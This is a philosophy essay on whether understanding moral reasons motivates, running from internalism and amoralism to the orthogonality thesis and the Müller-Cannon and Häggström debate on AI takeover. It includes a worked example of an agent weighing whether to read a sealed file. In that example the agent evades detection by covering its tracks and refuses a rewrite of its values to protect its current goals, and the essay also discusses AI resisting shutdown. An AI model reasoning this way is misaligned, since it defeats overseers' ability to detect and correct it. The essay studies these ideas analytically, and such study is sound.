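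If the Humeans are right, an agent could know everything about what encryption is for and still have no motive to respect it, because it has no relevant desire. Their opponents allow that this knowledge could be enough to motivate the agent, but not all of them think it must be. Shafer-Landau, for example, holds that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves but sometimes fail to, as in extreme exhaustion or depression.

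### What internalists promise

Internalists hold that the link between judgement and motive is necessary. Let J stand for "she sincerely judges that she ought to leave the file closed", M for "she has some motive to leave it closed" and R for "she is practically rational". Writing □ for "necessarily", the unconditional form of internalism is

□(J → M),

and the conditional form, which Smith defended in *The Moral Problem* (1994), is

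□((J and R) → M).

The conditional form allows for a severely depressed clerk who judges that she ought to leave the file closed but feels no inclination either way. Some internalists replace R with another condition, such as being psychologically normal or morally perceptive. Externalists say that the link between moral judgement and motivation may be very reliable but is contingent on what the person happens to want.

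The strength of the conditional form depends on what "rational" means. The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that if being practically rational amounts to desiring to act as one judges best, then Smith's thesis is true by definition and tells us nothing about morality in particular. Smith's fuller account is that to judge an act right is to believe that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully informed and one's desires were coherent. On this view, someone who believes this and still has no desire to do the act is incoherent by her own standards. Many philosophers doubt that ordinary moral judgements have such elaborate content.

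Other cases have led internalists to weaken the claim further. In one, an aid worker decides after twenty years that she has done enough. She still judges that she ought to help the sick and poor, but the judgement no longer moves her, and she is neither depressed nor confused. Some internalists say her judgement counts as moral because it is connected with earlier ones that did move her. Jon Tresan considers a version in which a belief counts as moral if beliefs like it move people in the believer's society. An agent that learnt the word "wrong" from people moved by such beliefs could meet this condition while being indifferent itself.

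Even the unconditional form of internalism guarantees only that the clerk's judgement gives her some motive to leave the file closed. She will leave it closed only if that motive is stronger than the temptation to read the figures inside. Internalism sets no limit on that temptation, so however strong her motive is, a valuable enough contract would outweigh it. Internalists accept this, and generally take no position on how strong moral motivation is.

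Internalists also start from a judgement that the act is wrong, and an agent can know what encryption is for without judging that it would be wrong to read an encrypted file. For that knowledge to keep the agent from reading the file, the agent must conclude that reading it would be wrong, the conclusion must give it a motive not to, and that motive must outweigh any competing ones. Internalists argue only for the second step, but those who use internalism to argue that a superintelligence would have to be moral need all three.

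### Smith's argument from changes of mind

Smith's main argument for internalism starts from what happens when people change their moral opinions. A friend of his from graduate school used to believe that it was always right to maximise happiness. After years of argument, he came to think it was sometimes right to give extra benefits to his family and friends, even where no utilitarian could justify it. As his opinion changed, he stopped wanting to maximise happiness and began wanting to look after the people close to him. Smith thinks we would expect the same of any good and strong-willed person. Internalists can explain this easily, because they hold that if the friend was rational, judging that he ought to help his family was enough to make him want to.

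An externalist has to add a desire, most obviously a standing desire to do whatever is right. Combined with the friend's old belief, this desire made him want to maximise happiness, and combined with his new belief it makes him want to favour his family. Smith objects that this misdescribes good people. On the externalist's account, the friend helps his daughter as a way of doing what is right, whereas a good father simply cares about his daughter. Smith calls it "a fetish or moral vice" to care directly only about doing what one believes right. A clerk with the fetish would leave her rival's offer closed because that is right, with little concern for the rival himself, and would open it just as readily if someone persuaded her that opening it was right.

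Externalists have answered that one can want to do right and also care directly about people. Sigrun Svavarsdóttir adds that good people need not think about their desire to be moral. That desire may only help turn the judgement "I ought to help him" into a wish to help him, which may then persist without it. Other externalists suggest that good people have a second-order desire to acquire a direct concern for whatever is right. Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, finds this far-fetched. He thinks nobody without a theory to defend would describe Smith's friend as wanting to have new wants.

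Kauppinen's own answer distinguishes moral intuitions from moral beliefs, which philosophers tend to treat as the same state. An act can seem wrong to a person who believes that it is right, just as the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Huckleberry Finn, for example, believes that he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, but cannot bring himself to do it. Kauppinen calls how an act seems a moral intuition, and argues that intuitions move people because they consist of emotions such as anger or guilt. A person can form a moral belief without feeling anything, by inferring it from other beliefs or accepting it on somebody's word. Kauppinen therefore agrees with internalists about intuitions and with externalists about beliefs.

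This gives Kauppinen several ways to explain why motives follow changes of opinion. Suppose that Smith's friend became a utilitarian because Peter Singer's books made helping strangers seem as urgent to him as helping his family, and that he gave up the view when its consequences in particular cases began to seem wrong. A change in how things struck him altered both his belief and his motive, so we don't need a desire to do right as such to explain it. Kauppinen also accepts an explanation much like Smith's for people who fully grasp what "ought" implies and are rational enough to be guided by it. But he describes a man called Frank who has no moral intuitions, knows it, and relies on a friend whose moral views he trusts completely. When the friend tells him that utilitarianism is false, Frank changes his mind and then his conduct. We would need a desire to do whatever is right to explain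 Frank's change, and Kauppinen concedes that Frank is not morally perfect.

If this is correct, externalists can escape the charge of fetishism, since they no longer have to describe every good person as a Frank. But Kauppinen has to assume that the friend's feelings changed along with his beliefs and helped to change them, which Smith's story doesn't say. If years of argument convinced him first and his feelings changed later, the changes did not have a common cause, and one of the other explanations would have to apply.

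Kauppinen's account also implies that an agent's motivation to keep private messages private can depend on how it came to judge that they should stay private. A man whose relative once read his letters aloud at dinner will probably feel that exposing private messages is wrong, and that feeling comes with a motive. An employee who learnt on a training course that customer files are confidential, and believes it, may need a further reason to care.

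### The amoralist

An amoralist is someone who seems to make moral judgements but is not moved by them. Both forms of internalism are false if there could be a rational person who makes genuine moral judgements but is not motivated by them at all. In Svavarsdóttir's example, a man called Patrick could help a politically persecuted stranger at no apparent risk to himself. He readily agrees that he has a moral obligation to help, but says he can't be bothered and shows no regret afterwards.

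David Brink (1989) argued that we have to take seriously people who accept what morality requires but are indifferent to it, because their question is a serious one. Sceptics have long asked why they should do what morality requires, and the question seems to make sense even from someone who agrees about what it requires. An internalist must say that anyone who asks it with complete indifference is insincere or confused. Brink didn't think such indifference was common. If sympathy is a deep feature of human psychology, as Hume believed, then moral motivation can be "widespread and predictable" without being necessary. On this view, sympathy gives us reason to predict moral motivation only in creatures that have it.

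R. M. Hare had already suggested a reply for the internalist, which is that the amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. A convicted man who hopes for a shorter sentence may tell the judge in a remorseful voice that he knows what he did was "wrong". The blackmailer may use the word in the same way. This is harder to believe of Patrick, who, in Svavarsdóttir's fuller description, will discuss a controversial public policy at length and seems to take an independent stand on it. Richard Joyce builds a still more difficult case on the Marquis de Sade's character Eugenie, a well-brought-up girl corrupted by a group of libertines. She goes on calling charity good and trusts her own verdicts over everybody else's, but what she calls good now repels her. If she disagrees with everyone about what is wrong, she can't just be reporting what they say.

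Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, finds Eugenie too devilish to be plausible, but accepts that there could be people like Patrick who apply moral words to the same acts as the rest of us. She denies that this shows they understand the words. Her example, taken from Tyler Burge, is a man she names Albert, who can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone. He has a theory that sofas are really works of art or religious objects, that most would collapse under a person's weight, and that memories of people sitting on them are largely delusions. He applies the word correctly but has not understood what a sofa is. Smith had used a similar comparison with a person blind from birth who has a reliable method of naming colours. Externalists who treat Patrick's competence with moral words as proof of genuine moral judgement therefore assume something that internalists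 needn't grant.

Albert's odd remarks about sofas give him away, though, while Patrick says nothing odd about morality. Bromwich sees this difference. Patrick lacks only a disposition to act, so an internalist has to explain why that should count against his having made a moral judgement. She points out that many internalists hold other theories that would explain it. Some think a moral judgement is itself a kind of desire or attitude, and others think it is a kind of belief that motivates by itself. These theories are just as controversial as internalism, so although her reply shows that internalists can resist the amoralist without arguing in a circle, it gives others little reason to accept internalism.

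Internalists and externalists also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Svavarsdóttir puts it on internalists, because they rule out in advance one reasonable explanation of Patrick's behaviour, that he means what he says but doesn't care. Bromwich answers with Patrick's twin sister Patricia, who agrees that she ought to help and does. She says externalists rule out one explanation of Patricia's behaviour, that her judgement necessarily brought the motive with it. The cases aren't really parallel, because a single genuine case like Patrick's would refute the internalist claim of necessity, while externalists can accept that many people are motivated as Patricia is.

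Perhaps the two sides mean different things by a moral judgement. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* reports four survey experiments that test this idea on American adults recruited online, with between 80 and 169 people in each. Most participants read about someone who remembers all the reasons for doing something but no longer has any motivation to do it. Some then said whether this person "believes" he ought to do it, while others said whether, "at least on some level", he "thinks" he ought to.

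| Story | Yes, he "believes" it | Yes, on some level he "thinks" it |
|---|---|---|
| Politician who no longer cares about the poor | 60% | 78% |
| The same, but he won't help even at almost no cost | 46% | 69% |
| Politician who never supported the poor | 0% | 6% |
| Employee who now lies about his overtime | 17% | 76% |
| The same, and he knows of no moral reason to lie | 16% | 55% |
| Copy editor who stops correcting commas | 65% | 87% |

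The differences are statistically significant except in the case of the politician who never supported the poor. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* concludes that people have two notions of belief. A "thin" belief is just information stored as true, while a "thick" one also includes some feeling or commitment. Internalists would then be right about thick belief and externalists about thin belief, and much of their dispute would be about the meaning of "belief". The same pattern appears in the copy editor case, which involves commas, and this suggests that the pattern has little to do with morality.

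However, the two questions differ in more than one word, and "at least on some level" may encourage people to say yes. Hardly anyone said yes about the politician who never cared, which counts against this explanation. In any case, these answers are evidence of how people use "believes" and "thinks", and a survey could not discover whether someone like Patrick exists. If he does, the thin sense fits him well. It would also fit an agent that has stored the fact that it ought not to read other people's messages, along with everything else it knows about encryption, but gives that fact no weight.

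### Psychopathic offenders

Psychopathic offenders look like real-life amoralists. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation, poor self-control and a lack of guilt or empathy. If people with this disorder make ordinary moral judgements, they seem to give externalists an example of moral judgement without motivation. Peter Railton has also brought psychopathic offenders into the debate on intelligence and values.

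One test measures whether people can tell moral rules from conventions. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three will say it is all right to talk in class if the teacher allows it, but not to hit somebody, even with the teacher's permission. James Blair gave the test to a small sample of psychopathic offenders in the 1990s, and they tended not to make the distinction. Oddly, they erred on the strict side, saying that conventional offences would be wrong even if the authorities allowed them. Blair's results could mean that people who lack empathy don't see what is special about causing harm, but offenders in custody also have a reason to sound as strict as they can.

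Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) therefore changed the test so that strictness would not help. They told 109 imprisoned offenders in advance how many of the acts on a list belonged in the moral category, so nobody could do well by putting everything there. The offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. But some components of the score did, as did intelligence, so one can't conclude that every part of the disorder leaves moral knowledge intact. The result is also consistent with Hare's and Bromwich's views, since an offender can sort acts correctly if he knows what other people consider wrong, and both accept that an amoralist can know this.

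Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. All three groups judged it less permissible to do the harm with their own hands than from a distance, and their judgements followed the same pattern across the dilemmas. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

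With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference. A simple comparison of 14 people with 35 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The dilemmas measured judgements, not motives, so the "don't care" half of the conclusion also rests on what we know about psychopaths in general. A psychopathic offender might have some motive to behave well but act on impulse before that motive can take effect, which would be consistent even with unconditional internalism.

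Other studies have given mixed results. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* suggests that the wording of the question may be one reason. Its 102 participants, all students, were asked whether the sacrifice in each dilemma was acceptable and whether they would make it. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. Externalists expect this kind of gap, although saying what one would do in an imaginary emergency is very different from doing it. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements.

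A small relationship between psychopathy and moral judgement might still hide a real deficit. According to *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can reason about in words without responding to anyone's distress. When the researchers asked separately about causing physical harm and causing emotional distress, they found that psychopathy affected people's judgements.

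The participants may also be applying society's standards rather than their own. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study in which some people said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in what they think society accepts and in what they accept themselves. If a psychopathic offender knows that other people condemn fraud but doesn't personally think it is wrong, he is not an amoralist about fraud. He disagrees with those people, and internalists never claimed that their judgements would move him.

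### Patients with damage to the frontal lobes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roskies proposed a different counterexample to internalism in 2003: people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. They do well on tests of intelligence and reasoning, and they say the same things about right and wrong as everybody else, but they often fail to act accordingly. Their skin also doesn't show the small change in electrical conductance that emotionally charged pictures and events normally produce, which Roskies takes as evidence that they lack motivation.

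She relied on clinical research by others, much of it on very few patients. The best known is a man neurologists call EVR. After surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was in his thirties, he still reasoned well about social and moral problems, but he lost his savings in a bad business venture, could not keep a job and divorced twice. His decisions about his own interests were at least as poor as his conduct towards others. This supports a rival explanation from some researchers, that such patients have a general difficulty acting on what they know, which only sometimes shows up in moral situations.

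Skin conductance is also an indirect measure of motivation. People injured in adulthood are generally not violent, whereas those injured early in life sometimes are. Those injured as adults may be peaceful out of habit, or because their moral judgements still motivate them a little. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argue that the patients are motivated, and that if they are not, they may be using moral words in Hare's inverted-commas sense. The patients' judgements may not be entirely normal either. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) found that six patients with this kind of damage were unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several. Roskies herself wrote in 2007 that the evidence was inconclusive, because nobody had yet done the best-designed tests of the patients' thinking and behaviour.

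Some philosophers say that none of this research could bear on internalism, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. On this view, a patient who is not moved to act has not made a moral judgement, so no patient can be a counterexample. But then internalism cannot help us predict what anybody will do, and neither can a definition of understanding that includes being moved to act.

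### Ethics professors

Psychopaths and brain-injured patients are unusual in many ways besides their moral motivation. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) instead studied people with an unusual amount of practice in moral reasoning. To find out whether ethicists behave better than other academics, they surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects about matters such as voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with their mothers and eating meat.

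Judgement and behaviour differed most clearly on eating meat. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their previous evening meal, compared with 38 per cent of all the professors together. Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students, and all three groups answered about six in ten. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any of the issues.

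The survey of ethicists' conduct comes closer than the clinical studies to testing whether understanding makes good conduct more likely. By Hills's standards, ethicists should understand morality well, since they explain moral reasons and draw conclusions from them for a living. Internalists can reply that the ethicists may have felt more reluctance about what they ate but eaten it anyway, because a survey of conduct doesn't measure motives that people don't act on. But reluctance that never affects what people do has little practical value.

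There are other ways to explain the result. Perhaps people who find it hard to be good are more likely to take up ethics, and studying it improves them to about the average. Ethicists may be better at finding excuses, or may feel that their work is already enough of a moral contribution. The comparison groups were professors too, and presumably knew that they should answer students' emails, so the groups may have differed very little in the understanding that mattered. The behaviour was also mostly self-reported and concerned fairly minor matters.

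Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) avoided some of these problems by assigning 1,332 students to classes on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. They obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52 per cent of purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards the figure was 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat and still 52 per cent among the others. So teaching people about a moral question can change what they do, at least a little and for a while. The students could also watch a video on their topic, so it isn't clear whether the arguments or the pictures changed what they bought.

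## The orthogonality thesis

The professors, students and offenders in these studies were human, with similar brains, and most had grown up among people with moral feelings. An artificial agent need not have a similar brain or upbringing. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, presented in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is about all possible agents. He pictures intelligence and final goals as independent axes of a graph, so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom's examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

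Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This is narrower than what some philosophers call rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning around his preference, and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

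The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that can modify itself and wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong conceded in *General purpose intelligence* (2013) that the thesis is false if taken literally. He restricted it to goals that don't refer to the agent's intelligence and aren't so complex that they cripple the agent, as a goal would if the agent needed twenty years to check what it was. Both "open any file that contains the answer" and "never open a file that somebody has sealed" are well within these limits.

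The thesis would follow more easily from Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that no amount of knowledge can produce a motive without a desire, but Bostrom doesn't rely on that theory. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. He likewise argues that even if anyone who fully comprehends moral facts is necessarily moved by them, an agent could be extremely intelligent and still lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires.

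This last reply makes the thesis compatible with much of what internalists say. Someone could accept the thesis and still hold that anyone who fully understands why privacy matters has a motive to respect it, as long as she adds that a highly intelligent agent might not fully understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, likens this move to the "No True Scotsman" fallacy, in which people protect a generalisation by disqualifying every counterexample. He imagines an agent that can predict with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about right and wrong. If it still doesn't "truly understand", its lack of understanding makes no difference to what it can do.

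### Possible, easy and likely

People have used the orthogonality thesis to argue that a highly intelligent agent could give no weight to anybody's privacy, that such an agent would be no harder to build than an equally intelligent one that respects privacy, and that somebody is likely to build one. But the usual arguments for the thesis mostly concern whether such an agent is possible.

Bostrom argues mainly that we should not generalise from human beings. The minds of Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist. Evolution gave us our concern for food, offspring and reputation, and an artificial mind need not care about any of them. This removes a reason for thinking that intelligence must bring benevolence, but doesn't show that it can't. Yudkowsky adds that if it takes a million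 bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, so the claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. He admits that the argument is very generic. It also fails if the property is contradictory, like being a married bachelor, and anyone who thinks that understanding the purpose of encryption entails respecting it will regard understanding without respect as contradictory.

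Armstrong gives a more specific argument, based on a theoretical agent called AIXI. AIXI obtains as much reward as any agent could, whatever the reward is for, but no real computer could run it. Suppose that an agent like AIXI had the goal of opening sealed files, and tried to design a smaller agent with the same goal that could run on real machines. If it succeeded, a highly intelligent opener of sealed files would be possible in our world. The argument depends on whether it would succeed. Armstrong replies that anyone who denies the thesis must accept some very strong claims, such as that a human society that badly wanted to build such an agent would fail even with a million years and enormous resources. This makes the thesis harder to deny, but Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved it for agents that people could build.

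The claim about difficulty resembles what Yudkowsky calls the strong form of the thesis. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. He argues that the same reasoning could guide an agent that simply wanted paperclips, without the agent being twisted or having blind spots. In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares make a similar argument about a person who makes tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. Whatever lets this person work out how to make cubes could, in another mind, control action directly.

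The argument implies that an agent wanting other people's messages for their own sake could use the same methods as a codebreaker who reads them for a salary. Curiosity or getting on with colleagues may help the codebreaker do her job well, but Yudkowsky argues that an agent without curiosity could still investigate something because it saw that doing so would be useful.

The thesis is about how a finished agent thinks, and some goals may still be harder to give it than others. Yudkowsky himself says the thesis doesn't hold for every design, since a computable relative of AIXI can care directly only about its own sensory data. Bostrom expects it would be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. If so, respect for privacy may also be among the harder goals to instil.

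Armstrong suggests several ways in which people could give an intelligent system almost any goal they liked. Human motives range from those of saints to those of people who enjoyed public executions, and anyone able to build human-level systems could presumably copy any of them. For superhuman systems, he imagines an "oracle" that accurately answers questions about the world. An ordinary agent could ask the oracle which option would best achieve its goal, then take that option. Together they would amount to a superintelligent agent with the ordinary agent's goal. A thief with such an adviser would know which files to open and how. Someone who thinks that superintelligence brings benevolence could reply that the oracle would refuse to help the thief. Armstrong's oracle can't refuse, because he defines it as something that answers, but the two sides disagree partly about whether anything could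 know so much and still answer everyone.

None of this shows that anyone is likely to build an agent that ignores privacy. Bostrom notes that the thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that any particular goal would be easy to instil. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that it has no bearing on which goals are easy to create, though they argue separately that current training methods tend to produce strange and unintended ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the worry as being that a system will acquire inhuman drives that happen to score well in training but lead to disaster in unfamiliar situations. The essay accepts that this worry has force but finds it less alarming than they do, especially for systems of intermediate ability. Another reason for less concern is that most developers would rather not sell a product that reads its customers'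 private files, and they can test for this.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, come closer to the question of likelihood. They consider three ways in which greater intelligence might make a system behave better towards people. The system might find benevolence useful, keep a benevolent disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each is insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately prepare for it. Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Fox explained that benevolence is useful to a system only if others can monitor, punish and reward it, which we may not be able to do with a superintelligence. A system that was benevolent only because it was useful would resemble the clerk who fears the access record.

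### The sealed file

A small calculation shows how knowledge, skill and values combine in a decision. Suppose an agent wants the answer to a question and values having it at 10. It can try to read a sealed file that contains the answer, or it can search for the answer honestly. It values a breach of confidentiality at −w, so a larger w means that it cares more about confidentiality. Let p be the probability that it gets the answer from the file, and q the probability that it gets it by honest search. If the attempt to read the file counts as a breach whether or not it succeeds, the expected values are

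sealed file: 10p − w
honest search: 10q

and the agent goes for the file if

w < 10(p − q).

At first the file yields the answer with probability 0.9 and honest search with probability 0.5. The agent then goes for the file if w is below 10 × 0.4 = 4. Now suppose that it becomes better at decryption, so that the file is certain to yield the answer. The threshold rises to 5. If it then also becomes better at honest search, and finds the answer that way with probability 0.95, the threshold falls to 0.5. (If only a successful attempt counted as a breach, the thresholds would be about 4.4, 5 and 0.5.)

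| The agent's abilities | Threshold | w = 0 | w = 2 | w = 4.5 | w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first (p = 0.9, q = 0.5) | 4 | reads | reads | searches | searches |
| Better decryption (p = 1, q = 0.5) | 5 | reads | reads | reads | searches |
| Better honest search too (p = 1, q = 0.95) | 0.5 | reads | searches | searches | searches |

The agent with w = 4.5 leaves the file alone, then tries to read it, then leaves it alone again, although its values never change. Added capability can therefore make an agent's conduct better or worse, depending on which of its abilities improve. In the last row, the agent with w = 2 gives up an expected gain of only 0.5 by leaving the file alone, and it would have read the file if honest search had been much less reliable. That row alone therefore doesn't show that the agent has great respect for encryption.

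Knowledge of ciphers, files and search methods determines p and q, but not w. The agent with w = 0 may know exactly what the file's owner wants and why she encrypted it, but it will still read the file if doing so even slightly improves its chance of finding the answer.

Fear of punishment can deter the agent for a while. Suppose the penalty for a breach is 50 and the agent has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught. The expected penalty is 5, which is more than the 4 it would initially gain by going for the file, so it searches honestly. If it learns to cover its tracks and halves the risk, the expected penalty falls to 2.5 and it goes for the file. Fox saw this weakness in useful benevolence.

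The example also illustrates Bostrom's point about standing desires. Suppose that understanding the purpose of encryption necessarily gave every agent a w of 6. That would protect the file in all three rows of the table. But if an agent valued the answer at 100 instead of 10, the thresholds would be 40, 50 and 5, and a w of 6 would protect the file only in the third row.

### Whether beliefs and values are separate

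All this treats w as a number that somebody could change without changing the agent's beliefs. Armstrong distinguishes two things w could be. In some designs, a programmer writes the values into the system and the rest of the system works to satisfy them. The orthogonality thesis is then trivially true, because the programmer could have written other values. But human beings and neural networks don't have a separate, written list of values. If we assign them a w, it only summarises the preferences they already have.

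In that case, it can be hard for an observer to tell an agent's beliefs from its values. Suppose an agent at first searches honestly. Its w may be 5, or its w may be 0 and it mistakenly believes that the file would yield the answer with a probability of only 0.4. The two agents behave alike until somebody tells them the truth about the file, and then the second one opens it.

Knowledge can also change w itself. Suppose an agent minds breaches only because they hurt people. Then w = v × h, where h is the harm it expects and v is how much it cares about each unit of harm. An agent with v = 1 that expects a harm of 2 has w = 2, and reads the file. If it learns that the file is a medical record and that the patient would lose her job if it leaked, it may raise h to 8 and leave the file alone, so a better understanding of what the encryption protects improves its conduct. If it learns instead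 that the patient has already published the record, h may fall to zero. So w is independent of what the agent knows only if the agent cares about confidentiality for its own sake. Otherwise, only v is independent of knowledge, and an agent with v = 0 has w = 0 however much harm it expects.

McDowell would object that seeing the harm as a kind person sees it already includes being moved by it, so an agent that sees it that way can't have v = 0. The calculation can't refute him, because it is based on the assumption that h and v are different quantities. But the blackmailer can estimate h accurately without caring about her victim. Instrumental intelligence requires only that kind of estimate, so separating h from v seems safe for the knowledge Bostrom has in mind.

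Two separate quantities can also tend to change together. If a system learns to predict harm and to avoid it from the same examples, then the systems with the best estimates of h may usually have a high v. Whether this happens in language models depends on how they acquire their motives. Such a correlation wouldn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible, but it would matter a great deal to anyone predicting whether a particular system would open the file.

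### Müller and Cannon on two senses of "intelligence"

The calculation also holds w constant while the agent grows more capable. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this is hard to justify for the kind of agent that people fear. They are interested in the use of the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI might wipe out humanity, and they reconstruct that argument roughly as follows:

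1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI threatens the existence of humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A superintelligence that escapes our control is supposed to have general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities to a much greater degree. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow, so they ask whether either meaning would work in both.

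They find the orthogonality thesis implausible if both premises are about general intelligence, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to question that goal, and an intellect that far surpassed ours should be able to do the same.

If both claims are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the system would be so dangerous. Chess programs already play far better than people, but they have no information about the world beyond the board. In the usual story, a chess program becomes a threat when it realises that it could win more games if it had more computers or killed its opponents. To realise this, it would have to consider its whole situation, not only chess moves. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general,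 who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a system that can widen its view as a general does would stop before considering whether its goal was worth pursuing.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary descendant of the Go program AlphaGo. Those who fear AI expect it to be able to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everybody would improve its chances. Apparently it can't realize that it is better to keep a promise than to break it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. Similarly, one might ask why an agent clever enough to break a cipher would never wonder whether it ought to care more about the person who used it. They also quote the philosopher Vassend, who points out that the formal theory allows an agent to update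 its utility function and leave its probabilities alone. In the sealed file example, w could change with experience, just as p and q do.

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is to claim that no goal is better than any other, so a superintelligence would have nothing to discover by reflecting. They reply that defenders of the argument have neither stated nor justified this assumption. The second is to claim that a system could have the moral insight but lack the motivation to act on it. They accept that this might be possible, but think it needs its own defence, and that anyone who had one would no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

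Their complaint about the word "intelligence" is fair, since people can easily slide from "good at getting what it wants" to "like us, only more so". But their evidence about people is too weak to refute the orthogonality thesis. That people sometimes revise their goals shows only that general intelligence makes revision possible. The thesis is false of general intelligence only if agents that have it *must* give up certain goals, and plenty of people reflect carefully and keep bad ones, as the hedge fund manager does.

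The general considers many things that the soldier ignores, but she still wants to win the war, and she gives up a battle because doing so serves that goal. The comparison therefore doesn't show that broader thinking would change a system's goals. So it isn't arbitrary to expect the Go program to think about its electricity supply but keep trying to win at Go. Thinking about electricity can help it win, while doubts about the value of winning would have to motivate it in some other way.

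An agent may not need the full range of human abilities to escape control. It might surpass humans at hacking, persuasion and planning but have no particular talent for ethics.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. He says a superintelligence could certainly reflect on its final goal, and leaves open how often it would, but he expects it would rarely change that goal because it would have to judge any alternative by its current one. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether to care about ecosystems would ask which goal would lead to more paperclips.

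In the sealed file example, suppose that the agent with w = 0 could rewrite itself so that w = 6 after its decryption has improved, when p = 1 and q = 0.5. If it stays as it is, it will read the file. If it rewrites itself, it will search honestly. By its present values, reading the file is worth 10 and searching honestly is worth 5, so it refuses the change. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives this reasoning some independent support. Using decision theory, he finds that even if an agent's desires are chosen at random, instrumental rationality makes it somewhat biased towards preserving them, though this doesn't guarantee that it will.

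Häggström allows for exceptions when other agents are involved. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximiser adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offer to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did. The maximiser would accept, because accepting would lead to more paperclips. Bostrom had described a more peaceful case, in which an agent makes honouring its commitments a final goal, and lets others verify this, so that they will trust it. Suppose that people would share information worth 8 with the agent that has the sealed file, but only if they could see that its w was at least 6. Rewriting itself would then be worth 5 + 8 = 13, compared with 10 for staying as it is, so the agent would make itself care about confidentiality for its own sake.

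Häggström also answers the complaint about arbitrary limits on what the Go program can think by distinguishing between considering a claim and concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it won't conclude that it is, because it isn't. Similarly, he says, the program can consider whether killing all humans has "negative utility" but will conclude that it doesn't, because to this program "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go. This is the weakest part of his reply, because he changes the meaning of Müller and Cannon's words. His reply is stronger when he takes the claim to mean that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. He says the program may well see that this is true and ask why it should care. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point when they say that such a system "could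 ace a written exam on ethics" and still act only to produce more cubes.

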